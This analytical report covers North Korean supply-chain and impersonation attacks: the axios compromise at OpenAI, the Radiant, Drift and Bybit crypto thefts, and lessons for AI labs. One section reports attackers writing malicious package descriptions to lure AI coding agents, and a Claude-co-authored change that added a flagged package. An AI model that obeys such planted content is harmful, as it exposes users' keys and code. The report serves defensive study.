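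On the day of the attack, Google attributed it to UNC1069, a North Korean group that seeks money and has been active since at least 2018. Google has since renamed the group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, and tracks it separately from TraderTraitor. Larsen and colleagues recognised the malware as an updated version of a tool the group had used before, and found overlaps with servers from its earlier operations. The maintainer independently noticed that the fake meeting resembled a method Google had already documented for the group. These are good grounds for naming North Korea, but it is less clear what the hackers hoped to gain from so many unselected victims. Larsen and colleagues warned that passwords and keys stolen in this and other recent package attacks could enable further break-ins, extortion and cryptocurrency theft.

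### What axios exposed at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed on 10 April that it had run the compromised version of axios. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process that helped to sign its Mac applications had downloaded and run it on 31 March. The process had access to a signing certificate, which Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. It helped to sign ChatGPT Desktop, the browser Atlas and two versions of the coding tool Codex.

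Anyone who stole the certificate could have made a malicious program look like one of OpenAI's applications. OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely not successfully exfiltrated" the certificate, because of when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the process. It still treated the certificate as stolen. It issued new versions of its applications under a new certificate and worked with Apple to stop anyone from getting new software approved under the old one. It waited until 8 May to revoke the old certificate completely, because revoking it immediately could have blocked legitimate installations.

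OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, altered its software or compromised its "systems or intellectual property". Passwords and the keys that customers use to connect to its models were not affected, nor were its Windows, Linux and phone applications. OpenAI did not mention model weights in its notice, but they would fall under intellectual property, so it has in effect said that it found no sign of their theft. It has not described any check of the systems that hold them.

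These statements come from OpenAI, the company with the most to lose. It hired an outside forensics firm but neither named it nor published its findings. OpenAI inferred its conclusion about the certificate from timing, and Google found that the malware tried to delete parts of itself after running, which can make it harder to determine later what it did. But OpenAI gave a specific reason for its conclusion, required every Mac user to update, and reported no misuse of the certificate. The most reasonable reading is that a North Korean group's malware ran inside a frontier AI lab's software production process and probably took nothing of great value, though it remains unconfirmed whether the certificate was stolen.

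Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the hackers targeted it specifically. Its automated process downloaded the latest version of axios while that version was compromised, as anyone else downloading it then would have done. OpenAI traced the cause to a configuration mistake. The process used a label that could later point to different code, and it had no minimum waiting period before accepting new packages. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it then sped up the introduction of such waiting periods. It wrote this second notice because an attack on another family of JavaScript packages had forced it to replace its signing certificates again, with the old ones due to go out of use on 12 June.

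### A North Korean package in an AI-assisted change

At OpenAI, an automated process installed a version of a package that people had chosen long before. In another case from 2026, an AI model helped add the harmful package to a small program that trades cryptocurrency automatically, apparently built for a programming contest. The security company ReversingLabs found the package there. The record of a change made to the program's code on 28 February lists Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as co-author. The findings became public in April in The Hacker News' *New Wave of DPRK Attacks Uses AI* (2026).

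The change added a package with useful functions for the Solana blockchain. The package contained no malicious code of its own, but it required a second package that stole passwords and keys from any computer where it ran. This separation let the hackers keep using the first package when the second was removed. After npm removed an earlier version of the second package in October 2025, the hackers published a replacement the same day and made the first package require it instead. ReversingLabs counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months.

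ReversingLabs argues that the hackers wrote the package descriptions for AI coding agents, which choose packages partly by reading them. The descriptions were detailed and boastful, and in January a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work, had mentioned that the Solana package had just the function it needed. That makes two known uses, both involving AI, which is suggestive but too little to support ReversingLabs' further claim that the packages worked better on AI agents than on people. Claude's name as co-author of a change also doesn't show who picked the package. The programmer may have asked for it, or Claude may have proposed it and the programmer accepted.

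The consequences are also easy to overstate. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent*, an incident record with AI-generated text, classifies the case as actual harm to property. ReversingLabs reports that the malware gave the hackers access to users' wallets and funds, but gives no figure for losses and identifies no one who lost money. The company attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group known for fake job interviews, because the campaign resembles the group's earlier ones.

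Two details matter more for AI labs than the trading program does. First, from March 2026 the malware, which was built to rob cryptocurrency users, also copied the complete source code of projects it found. Second, ReversingLabs says it had listed the harmful package as malicious since its release, months before the February change. ReversingLabs has a commercial interest in this point because it sells the kind of scanning that would have used the listing. Still, the attack required no unknown technique, and neither the model nor the person who accepted its work checked the existing warning.

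### Reach, selection and discovery

Researchers track the hackers in these cases as four separate groups, so tampering with suppliers is not limited to one team. The cases differ most in how many of the victims within reach the hackers exploited, and in how long the attacks went unnoticed.

| Case | Possible reach | Known victims | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_TRADER | 97 downloads | 3CX, through one employee, and at least four other organisations | Online for nearly a year |
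| 3CX | More than 600,000 organisations | Backdoor on fewer than ten machines seen by Kaspersky | Hackers inside the company for months, possibly over a year |
| JumpCloud | More than 200,000 organisations | Fewer than ten devices at fewer than five organisations | Under three days to the first alert, 15 days to find the affected customers |
| axios | Over 100 million weekly downloads | Organisations in at least 15 industries and 13 countries | About 40 minutes, with removal after three hours |
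| AI-assisted change | Users of one small trading program | No confirmed loss | One to two months from the change to publication |

The times in the table start from different kinds of events. JumpCloud's is measured from when the hackers deceived an employee, and axios's from when they published the first bad version, although they had begun targeting the maintainer two weeks earlier. It is fairer to measure both from when the malware first went out to customers. JumpCloud then took eight days to find it, even though its investigators were already looking, while outsiders spotted the axios malware within the hour.

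The attackers' choice of targets probably explains much of that difference. Few people have a chance to notice malware on fewer than ten devices, whereas security companies inspect new packages as they appear, including a bad release of axios. Vanderlee and Carrera also find that, across recent attacks, tampering with open-source packages usually takes much less planning than breaking into a software company, but people discover it much sooner. They describe attacks through a company's own product as rare and mostly narrowly targeted. Their leading example is the compromise of a developer's computer that led to the Bybit theft.

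Early discovery did not protect OpenAI, because its automated process only had to run once within the three hours to download and execute the malware. No employee had to make a mistake that day. In a narrower attack, a lab might be the only recipient, with no other victims to raise the alarm. The 3CX and JumpCloud hackers could search a long list of customers for the few worth robbing, and a group that wanted model weights could search for a lab in the same way.

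The public record probably understates how often that kind of attack happens. Vanderlee and Carrera can count only the cases that someone has identified. The 3CX hackers might have stayed hidden longer if they had sent their tainted application to ten customers instead of offering it to all of them.

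## Impersonated business contacts at Radiant Capital (2024) and Drift Protocol (2026)

UNC4736, the North Korean group that Mandiant linked to the tainted 3CX application, also stole about $50 million from the lending platform Radiant Capital in October 2024. This time the group wrote to a developer in the name of someone who had worked for the company, instead of going through a software supplier. In April 2026, North Korean hackers took about $285 million from the trading platform Drift Protocol after people posing as a trading firm had spent six months doing business with its staff.

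On both decentralised finance platforms, programs on a blockchain hold customers' deposits and carry out loans and trades automatically. A few people can change those programs through a multisignature wallet, and anyone who gets enough of them to sign a malicious transaction can take the deposits.

### Radiant: a file from a former contractor

Radiant let users deposit and borrow cryptocurrency across several blockchains. On 11 September 2024, one of its developers received a Telegram message from someone pretending to be a former contractor. According to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*, the sender asked for comments on a report about a recent hack at another cryptocurrency company. SecurityWeek's *$50 Million Radiant Capital Heist Blamed on North Korean Hackers* describes a request for feedback on a new opportunity in auditing blockchain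 programs. Both versions could be right if the impostor offered the report as a sample of that new work.

The message linked to a compressed file with a PDF inside, which installed a backdoor on Macs. Radiant's staff often reviewed PDFs, so the developer sent the file to colleagues for their opinion, and it infected several more computers. The hackers had to deceive only the first reader about who they were, because everyone else got the file from a real colleague.

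Important transactions at Radiant needed three signatures from a pool of eleven signers, according to the blockchain security company Halborn. Radiant's post-mortem, as reported in The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen*, found that the hackers had infected the devices of at least three long-standing, trusted developers and had probably tried to infect others. These developers worked in different places, which made a coordinated physical attack less likely. They used hardware wallets, small devices that keep a private key away from the computer, but a hardware wallet will sign a harmful transaction if its owner approves it.

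On 16 October, five weeks after the message, the signers carried out a routine adjustment that needed several signatures. Their screens showed the transaction they expected, while the malware sent a different one for signing. Radiant said the signers had simulated the transaction beforehand and checked its data without finding any discrepancy. The hackers used the signatures to empty the main lending markets, then took more from users who had given Radiant's programs standing permission to move their tokens. They removed the backdoor from the developers' machines immediately afterwards.

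Published loss figures differ partly because of the standing permissions. The security company Hacken, in *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack*, counts $48 million from the attack itself and another $5–6 million taken through permissions. Halborn's estimate of $53 million fits both that total and the roughly $52.8 million in cryptocurrency that researchers saw the thief holding afterwards.

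### Drift: half a year of ordinary business

Drift was the largest exchange on the Solana blockchain for perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let traders bet on a price. A few days after the theft, Drift (2026) published a preliminary account of how the hackers had approached its "contributors", the people who work on the project.

In autumn 2025, several people introduced themselves to Drift contributors at a major cryptocurrency conference. They said they represented a quantitative trading firm that wanted to connect its business to Drift. They understood the technology, knew how Drift worked and had verifiable professional backgrounds. They and the contributors set up a Telegram group at the first meeting and discussed trading strategies there over the following months. The supposed traders also kept seeking out particular contributors in person at conferences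 in several countries.

Between December and January, the firm opened a Drift vault, a pool of money that it would trade under a stated strategy. It filled in the required form, took part in several working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of its own money. Talks continued through February and March, and contributors met the group in person again, having by then known its members for nearly half a year.

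The group had also been sharing links to tools and applications it claimed to be building, as real trading firms do. Drift described two possible ways the group used these to gain access, but gave no date for either. Drift believes that one contributor may have copied code that the group presented as the website for its vault, and that opening it may have infected the computer without any warning. The group also persuaded a second contributor to install a test version of what it said was its wallet application. The group's chats and malware disappeared just as the theft took place, which suggests the group was responsible but also left investigators with less to examine.

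The hackers did the rest of their preparation on the blockchain, where outsiders could reconstruct it. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) traces it back to 11 March, when the hackers withdrew a small sum from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes funds to hide their origin. They used the money to create a worthless token, CarbonVote, and traded it among themselves so that it appeared to be worth about one dollar.

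They also needed control of Drift's Security Council, the five signers who held its administrative powers. On 23 March at least two of the five unknowingly approved transactions that the hackers could store and use later, according to Security Affairs' *North Korea–linked hackers drain $285M from Drift in sophisticated attack*. On 27 March Drift moved to a new council arrangement in which any two of the five signers could approve an action, which then took effect without delay. By 30 March the hackers had apparently also obtained two signatures under the new arrangement.

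On 1 April, about a minute after Drift made a test withdrawal, the hackers used the stored approvals to take over. They made Drift accept CarbonVote as collateral, raised the withdrawal limits and deposited tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the invented price. They then withdrew real assets against this collateral in 31 transactions over roughly 12 minutes.

It is still unclear why the signers approved the transactions. The Record's *Drift crypto platform confirms $280 million stolen in hack* quotes Drift's first statement, in which Drift blamed "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals" and probable social engineering. TRM Labs says that the signers approved transactions that looked routine. The hackers could have persuaded them, or malware could have misled them as it had at Radiant. Drift did not say whether the two contributors with suspected infections were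 also signers. But it removed "compromised wallets" from the council after the theft, so the intrusion evidently reached at least some of the signers.

TRM Labs argues that removing the delay created the weakness the hackers exploited. A delay would have given Drift time to notice the takeover and cancel it. But the hackers had collected their first approvals four days before the delay was removed. Either they knew the change was coming, or they had a plan they thought would work despite the delay. The new arrangement held them up for only about three days, which suggests that they could still manipulate some of the signers or their computers.

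Drift first put the loss at $280 million, and TRM Labs put it at $285 million. On 16 April, Drift published an itemised list of stolen tokens totalling $295.7 million. The differences probably come from incomplete early counts and pricing the tokens at different times. The hackers moved most of the money to Ethereum within hours. About a month later, Drift (2026) reported that four wallets under the hackers' control held ether worth about $293 million. Drift described most of the stolen assets as "traceable and contained", but only about $3.4 million in stablecoins was frozen, and two other transfers were held up on their way between blockchains.

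### Who carried out the thefts

Mandiant investigated the Radiant theft and concluded with high confidence that a group connected with North Korea was responsible. It identified the group as UNC4736. The United States and South Korea later also blamed North Korea in the *Joint Statement on Cryptocurrency Thefts by the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025). Japan signed the statement but did not join the attribution. The other two governments said they had relied on "detailed industry analysis", so their attribution may add little to Mandiant's finding.

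Investigators suspected North Korea in the Drift case within a day. TRM Labs said North Korea was probably responsible, partly because the hackers had launched their token during the morning in Pyongyang. Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, saw several signs of a North Korean operation but noted that North Korea's role had not been confirmed.

In April, Drift said with "medium-high confidence" that the Radiant hackers were responsible, although The Hacker News (2026) reported this as medium confidence. Money used to prepare the attack led back to the same hackers, and the false identities overlapped with ones from earlier North Korean operations. Drift added that Mandiant had not yet reached a conclusion. Others repeated the link less cautiously, and the law firm Crowell & Moring described it to clients on 27 April in *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026).

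In June, Drift (2026) announced that Mandiant had "conclusively attributed" the theft to a different North Korean group, UNC6862, which has direct ties to others that had carried out similar attacks. Drift published only a summary of the evidence. North Korea's responsibility is well supported in both cases, but it would be wrong to treat the thefts as the work of one team that grew more ambitious. The traced money may show only that the two groups share funds or the people who handle their money.

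The hackers also had help. Drift said the people who came to the conferences were not North Korean nationals, and that North Korean groups operating at this level use intermediaries for such meetings. Drift did not identify these people or say whether they knew who they were working for.

### What the deception cost the attackers

The hackers who used a fake company to deceive the maintainer of axios needed about two weeks. The Radiant hackers needed five weeks, and the Drift hackers needed about half a year.

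| | Radiant Capital | Drift Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| First contact to theft | 35 days | About six months |
| Form of contact | Telegram | Telegram, working sessions and meetings in several countries |
| Attackers' money on the platform | None reported | More than $1 million |
| People deceived | One developer by the false identity, others by the forwarded file, at least three by their screens | Several contributors by the false firm, two of them probably infected, and at least two signers |
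| Signatures needed | 3 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
| Loss | About $50 million | $285–296 million |

The deposit at Drift was about a third of one per cent of the amount stolen. The group could have withdrawn it, so it was not necessarily an expense, but Drift has not said what happened to it. The costs the group could not recover were travel, the intermediaries' pay and months of work by people who could discuss trading strategies convincingly. Nobody has published an estimate of these costs.

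The Radiant operation falls well within the budget of RAND's third class of attacker, which can spend up to $1 million. The Drift operation probably exceeded that budget if the deposit counts, which would put it in the fourth class, though nothing published suggests it came close to that class's limits.

The longer deception also earned about as much for the time it took. The attackers stole roughly $10 million from Radiant for each week between first contact and theft, and about $11 million from Drift. But both of these operations succeeded. A false trading firm that spent six months courting a platform and got nothing would probably never appear in the public record, so the average return on such operations must be lower. On the other hand, one false firm could court several platforms at the same conferences. Drift asked other teams that suspected they had met the same group to come forward.

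During the months of contact, the hackers asked detailed questions about the product and sought out specific contributors, which also gave them many chances to learn how Drift worked and who mattered. A stranger who only sends a convincing PDF learns much less. It is unclear how much this knowledge helped with the final attack, because anyone can see a good deal on the blockchain about which wallets can approve what.

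### What staff could have noticed

At Radiant, the developer could have contacted the former contractor through a different channel before opening the file. This would have taken a few minutes and would probably have exposed the impersonation. The colleagues who received the file next could less realistically be expected to do the same, because they knew the sender, who really had sent it.

The second chance came at signing. Radiant described the attack as "virtually invisible" to normal checks. But Safe, the company whose wallet software the signers used, told CryptoSlate that its interface had worked properly and that the cause was "a blind signing error", meaning that the signers had approved a transaction without being able to see what it contained. Each company had a reason to prefer its own version, but both can be true. The infected computers displayed false information, and the signers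 had no reliable independent view of what their hardware wallets were signing. They needed to check the transaction on a machine that the hackers did not control, because checking more carefully on the infected computers would not have helped.

The signers did have one warning, which Radiant recalled as "minor glitches and error messages" during the routine procedure. Such errors are common in complicated software, so it would be unfair to say the signers should have recognised an attack. But even without recognising it, they could have followed a rule to stop whenever signing failed unexpectedly and repeat the check on a clean device.

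Critics blamed Radiant's rules more than its developers. CryptoSlate (2024) reported that Mudit Gupta, security chief at the blockchain company Polygon Labs, called the theft a "key management failure" because three of eleven signatures were enough. Halborn pointed out that eleven signers gave the hackers many possible targets. A higher threshold would have made the theft harder, but perhaps not by much. The signers lived far apart but exchanged files as colleagues do, so one infected document could reach several of them. As at Ronin, the hackers faced fewer separate obstacles than the number of signatures suggested.

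The Drift contributors had less reason to be suspicious. Japanese officials had recommended asking an unknown contact for a video call, and these contacts repeatedly appeared in person. They had employment histories and professional networks that Drift believes they had spent months building to withstand checks, so a background check would presumably have found nothing wrong. They also had more than $1 million on the platform, which most people would take as good evidence of a serious customer.

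The danger to the council came from contributors running the trading firm's software on devices that may also have been used to approve administrative actions, or that could lead the hackers to such devices. The contributors could have kept trusting the firm, meeting it and taking its money without endangering the council. Crowell & Moring concluded that the hackers had exploited human trust and that the theft was not a hack in the traditional sense, which overstates the role of the relationship. Staff can notice a request to run a partner's software without judging whether the partner is genuine. The request is the same either way, and a genuine partner's computer might be infected too.

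Drift's staff could also have questioned the removal of the delay on 27 March. No published account explains why they removed it or suggests that the hackers persuaded them to. The project had no reason at that point to think it was under attack, but the delay was meant to protect against attacks that nobody had noticed.

### What each project changed

Radiant's team created new wallet addresses for each member on clean devices, and the company called on the industry to verify transactions at the device level. Radiant had already paid for several code audits by well-known firms, but such audits do not examine developers' computers. Hacken argues that Radiant's automated response was also unprepared for this kind of attack, and asks whether a better one could have saved the $18 million lost on one of the affected blockchains.

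Despite these changes, Radiant began to wind down on 1 June 2026, having recovered none of the stolen money, according to BeInCrypto's *Radiant Capital Ends DAO Operations 18 Months After $50 Million Exploit* (2026). The Defiant's *Radiant Capital Winds Down to a $2M Husk* (2026) reports that the platform then held $2.2 million, though it had once held more than $300 million. The theft explains only part of that decline, since Radiant held only about $75.5 million around the time of the theft and had already lost $4.5 million to a different kind of attack in January 2024.

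Drift planned a more thorough rebuild. Each signer would have to use a device reserved for signing and check every transaction outside the main signing screen. Critical administrative actions would take effect only after a delay, with alerts sent during that time. Drift also said it would disable the feature that let the hackers store approvals, and would share the signers' identities only with people who needed to know them.

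Most of these measures match a step in the attack. A dedicated device would have kept the trading firm's code away from the signing keys, and an independent check might have revealed what the signers were really approving on 23 and 30 March. The delay is probably the most valuable measure, because it could still have worked after the hackers had deceived everyone they needed to. It only works if someone reads the alerts and has the authority to cancel the action in time. Keeping signers' names private is weaker protection against people who spend half a year getting to know the team.

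These were plans, and some needed a vote by Drift's community. Drift had aimed to reopen by the end of June 2026, after two outside audits, and at the start of that month it was still rebuilding. It had only about $3.8 million in assets left to start repaying customers' losses of $295 million. The rest was to come mainly from future trading revenue and up to $147.5 million in support from the stablecoin company Tether and other partners.

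Drift also promised quarterly security sessions and a culture in which staff report incidents quickly. These promises are harder to check than a delay written into a program. But the only warning at Radiant was a few error messages, which could have helped only if a signer had thought them worth reporting.

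## The altered approval screen in the Bybit theft (2025)

At Radiant, the hackers had to infect at least three developers' computers to mislead them about what they were signing. Four months later, in February 2025, TraderTraitor took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. Both companies used wallet software from Safe. Bybit's signers opened it as a website, which the hackers altered.

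Bybit hired two security companies, Sygnia and Verichains, which reported five days after the theft. Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe hired Mandiant and published preliminary findings about two weeks after the theft. Bybit and Safe would each have preferred the other to be at fault, so the facts their investigators agree on are more reliable than most in these cases.

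### From one laptop to the wallet website

On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded a project disguised as a stock-investment simulator, which infected the developer's Mac. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, which summarises the Safe and Mandiant findings, adds that the project contacted an internet address registered two days earlier. The attackers probably used social engineering to get the developer to download it, because TraderTraitor had previously approached developers at exchanges on Telegram and asked for help with a technically similar project. Safe told DL News that it was still investigating how the file had reached the laptop.

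The developer was one of very few people with extensive access to Safe's account at Amazon Web Services, the cloud provider that stored the files for Safe's website. The hackers first entered that account on 5 February and spent the next two weeks studying it.

The attackers replaced a file on the website with an altered version at 15:29 UTC on 19 February, according to the Verichains report quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025). *Billion-dollar coup* (heise online) dates the change to 17 February. Verichains' date is more likely right, because it comes with an exact time and The Hacker News also gives 19 February. The earlier date may refer to a preparatory step.

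Anyone who used the website could have loaded the altered file, but it affected almost none of them. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports Sygnia's finding that the file took effect only for transactions from two addresses. One was Bybit's and the other probably belonged to the hackers. Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack* confirms that the code did not target other users. The file was online for almost 47 hours before the theft, and no published account mentions anyone noticing it. As with JumpCloud, the other customers had nothing to report because the attack targeted very few of them.

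On 21 February Bybit wanted to move ether out of a cold wallet, whose keys it kept offline. Chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to approve the transfer. Zhou was at home in Singapore and opened a link sent through Safe, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. The page appeared to show a routine transfer. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) explains that the executives were actually approving the replacement of the program that controlled the wallet with one written by the attackers. The replacement took effect at 14:13 UTC, and the hackers then emptied the wallet.

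Two minutes after the malicious transaction, the attackers put a clean file back on the website. They also deleted their malware and the record of the commands they had entered from the developer's laptop. About half an hour after approving the transfer, Zhou got a call from Bybit's chief financial officer, who said all the ether was gone.

The hackers' clean-up worked better on the laptop than on the website. Safe and Mandiant warned that the material deleted from the laptop left gaps in their reconstruction. But the signers' browsers and a public web archive had saved copies of the altered website file that the hackers could not reach, which is largely why Bybit's investigators could identify the cause within days.

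The FBI named TraderTraitor on 26 February, before Safe published Mandiant's evidence. Mandiant found that the hackers had hidden behind a commercial privacy service and used a version of Linux designed for security testing, a combination it had often seen from the group. Many other people use both, so this is weak evidence by itself. The internet address that the fake simulator contacted is stronger evidence, because it was almost identical to one with a North Korean connection that the security firm SlowMist had reported, and both had been registered through the same company.

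### Why Bybit's own systems looked clean

Sygnia found the altered code on every computer that Bybit had used to start and sign the transaction. The code had arrived from Safe's website with the rest of the page. On the day of the theft, *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, had given the provisional view that the hackers had probably infected several signers' devices, which was reasonable after Radiant.

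When someone opens a web page, the browser downloads the site's code and runs it. The executives had meant to visit Safe's site, and the file came from Safe's real storage, so the hackers didn't need a Bybit password or a program installed on a Bybit machine. Bybit's security staff would have seen three executives using their usual wallet software.

Bybit (2025) announced on 27 February that neither of its investigators had found any compromise of its infrastructure. This is accurate, and Safe's findings support it, but the hackers' code still ran on Bybit's computers, inside the page where the executives approved the transfer. Bybit could have searched its whole network for intruders on the morning of the theft and found nothing wrong.

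### A stolen session and an unreviewed file

Safe required a second factor, a proof of identity in addition to the password, every 12 hours for work on its cloud settings. The developer supplied it at the start of each session. The hackers then stole the session tokens, probably through the malware on the laptop, and could use the sessions without passing the check themselves.

The rule did restrict the attackers. According to heise online, they tried several times to set up their own access and failed, so they had to use the developer's sessions and work when the developer did. The Hacker News describes this timing as an attempt to avoid attention. Both explanations may be true.

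A shorter time limit would probably not have kept the hackers out. A 12-hour session would have expired many times between 5 and 19 February, so they must have obtained new tokens repeatedly. They could presumably have continued as long as the laptop stayed infected. AI labs whose engineers manage cloud systems from ordinary laptops would face the same problem, however strong their login procedure.

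Safe might have noticed other signs. The developer worked on a Mac, while the intruders connected through a privacy service and appeared to be using Linux. After the DMM Bitcoin theft, the Japanese authorities advised looking for sessions on computers the company did not issue, and that advice would have applied here. It is unclear from published accounts whether Safe made such checks.

Safe also required colleagues to review changes to its product. After Safe published the preliminary findings, a user on X asked how the hackers had got their code past the reviewers. Rahul Rumalla, Safe's chief product officer, answered only that they had cleverly got around many precautions. Citing the employee's privacy, Rumalla also declined to say whether the laptop was a private or a work machine, or whether the developer's role was publicly known.

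The security researcher pcaversaccio told The Block that the laptop gave the hackers access to Safe's cloud storage, where they placed the malicious file directly. Reviewers normally examine the source code that developers submit, but customers receive finished files made from it. The hackers apparently changed a finished file and left the source code alone. This fits a statement by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's source code or blockchain programs.

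If so, the rule requiring two people to review the source code did not cover what one person's account could put on the website afterwards. Safe could have detected the change by comparing the files it was sending to customers with the versions its staff had approved.

### Three approvals through one display

No single person at Bybit could carry out the transfer, a rule that protects against a dishonest executive or a stolen key. The hackers had neither, but they had altered the approval page that all three executives trusted. More generally, Syed and colleagues describe how a group of approvers can endorse the same malicious request if they all rely on one compromised approval service.

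A second approval helps only if the second person might catch what the first one missed. If three signers check independently and each overlooks a false transaction one time in ten, all three will overlook it only one time in a thousand. But if they all read the same convincing false page, the second and third checks add little, so requiring more signers would have done little to protect Bybit. An AI lab that required two people to approve an export of model weights would have the same weakness if both relied on the same internal page to see what they were approving.

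The executives had a second display, the small screens on the hardware wallets they signed with, which were made by the French company Ledger. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM, Chainalysis expert Fierman says that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. That would explain how the theft got past the hardware, but how much the signers could have learned from those details is less clear.

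Wallets often explain complicated transactions poorly. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) note that even modern wallets may show raw addresses and strings of code. They also surveyed 50 wallet users, three quarters of whom had more than a year's experience. In the survey, 64% mainly trusted a familiar interface or brand, while 32% relied on data they could verify.

In a second study, Qin and Duan showed 30 people simulated signing requests. About 43% said they would sign a request involving a suspicious contract, the same share as for an ordinary spending approval, and 40% would have signed a phishing request. The participants were individuals looking at test screens, with no company money at stake, so the figures can't show how careful Bybit's executives were, but they make Zhou's account easy to believe. TechRepublic's *How North Korea Pulled Off the $1.5B Bybit Hack*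 quotes Zhou, who signed last, as saying the transaction looked like "business as usual".

Syed and colleagues explain that European banking rules address a related risk by requiring the code that approves a payment to be specific to one amount and one payee, so that the code becomes invalid if either changes. A blockchain signature is also valid only for a particular transaction, but Bybit's signers had no dependable way to find out which transaction they were signing. This theft is not the only reason to give signers a separate way to check.

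Auditors had examined the wallet's underlying program but not the interface through which people approved transactions, according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026), which compares published audits with real thefts. The paper lists the cause as phishing of the signers, which does not match forensic reports that the hackers got in through a Safe developer, but its point about the audits still holds. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) argues that companies should also use threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and through which of its parts. Trail of Bits sells this service, but a review that began by asking what the signers relied on would have led to Safe's website fairly quickly.

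*Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) adds that Bybit did not monitor its signing process in real time for unusual approvals. Such monitoring would have had to hold the transaction before it took effect, because a later alarm would have been too late.

### The dispute between Bybit and Safe

By 27 February the two companies agreed on how the hackers had got in, but they still disagreed about how this reflected on each of them. Both made accurate statements that left out their own part in the theft. Bybit stressed that its own systems were intact and that the stolen credentials of a Safe developer had allowed the hackers to "totally deceive" its signers. Safe stressed that its programs had no flaw and called the difficulty of verifying transactions a challenge for the whole industry.

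Changpeng Zhao, the former chief executive of Binance, accused Safe of using vague language "to brush over the issues". He also asked how hackers had broken into the developer's machine and why that machine had access to an account operated by Bybit. Safe's later findings largely resolve the second question. The attack did not require the developer to have access to Bybit's wallet, because the ability to change the website was enough to mislead the people who had access.

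Other critics blamed Bybit for its choice of software. Safe's product was free and open to anyone. Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, told the New York Times that it suited hobbyists better than an exchange holding billions of dollars for customers. Ledger sells a competing system for companies and also made the devices the signers had used, so it had its own reasons to direct attention to Safe. Rumalla replied that some of the largest organisations in the industry relied on Safe's products.

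Zhou largely accepted the criticism. "We should have switched to a better system and moved away from Safe," he told the newspaper, as quoted in heise online's *Biggest theft in history*. According to Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*, Bybit had noticed three to four months earlier that Safe did not work well with its other security systems, though this compatibility problem was not a warning of theft. The same article says the security company Check Point had warned in July 2024 that criminals could misuse one of Safe's functions to manipulate transactions.

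The Radiant theft was the clearest warning, and Safe had blamed it on blind signing. Both companies therefore had good reason to know that a signer might approve something other than what the screen showed. The February theft was new in that the false display came from Safe.

Unchained's *What Bybit and Safe Got Wrong*, which introduces an interview with Mudit Gupta of Polygon Labs, calls the theft entirely preventable and asks why Bybit kept $1.5 billion in a single wallet, probably the hardest question for Bybit. Safe was responsible for a system in which one developer's session could change what customers saw. But Bybit decided how much money to manage through Safe's website and whether to check transactions by other means. It could have divided the funds among several wallets without knowing anything about Safe's internal security, and a single false approval would then have cost it much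 less.

### What each company changed

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced all its credentials and restored the wallet in stages. It also expanded its monitoring and wrote guidelines on checking transactions before signing. According to CoinGape's *Safe Confirms Full Infrastructure Reset After February Bybit Hack*, Safe temporarily limited outside access to the service that handles transactions, tightened its firewall rules and switched off direct signing with hardware wallets. Users could still connect their wallets by another route.

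Safe had outsourced technical work to a separate development company, an arrangement that CoinDesk's *Safe Establishes New Development Firm to Attract Institutions* describes as common in the industry. It later moved this work to Safe Labs, a new firm directly under its non-profit foundation, with Rumalla as chief executive. This gives Safe more direct control over its developers' devices and access, though employees can fall for a fake project as easily as contractors.

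Bybit moved most of its funds out of Safe wallets on the day of the theft and began to look for alternatives. The move ended its dependence on the website the hackers had altered, but it would not protect Bybit from the same kind of attack on a new supplier unless its signers also had a separate way to check what they were approving.

Unlike DMM Bitcoin, Bybit survived. It held as much as $20 billion in customer deposits but did not have enough ether to cover the loss, so it drew on its reserves and borrowed from other firms. The rival exchange Bitget lent it 40,000 ether, worth about $100 million, without interest or collateral. Zhou said that Bybit had processed every requested withdrawal within 12 hours.

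Bybit recovered very little of the stolen money. In early March 2025 Zhou reported that 77% of the funds were still traceable, 20% had "gone dark" and 3% were frozen. By then the thieves had converted about 83% into bitcoin and spread it across 6,954 wallets. Bybit offered rewards for help in finding and freezing the funds, and had paid out more than $2.3 million by June, according to a company press release that AAP carried as *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security*. By August 2026, when Bybit was pursuing the assets in court, it had recovered about $48.4 million, and exchanges and other custodians had frozen another $30.5 million, SecurityBrief UK reported. The two sums total about 5% of what the hackers took.

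## The Binance theft (2026)

Thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026. They had got into three engineers' computers over several months, then had Binance's signing service authorise the transfers automatically. They did not have to deceive anyone into approving a payment, whereas three executives had to approve the transfer in the $1.5 billion Bybit theft.

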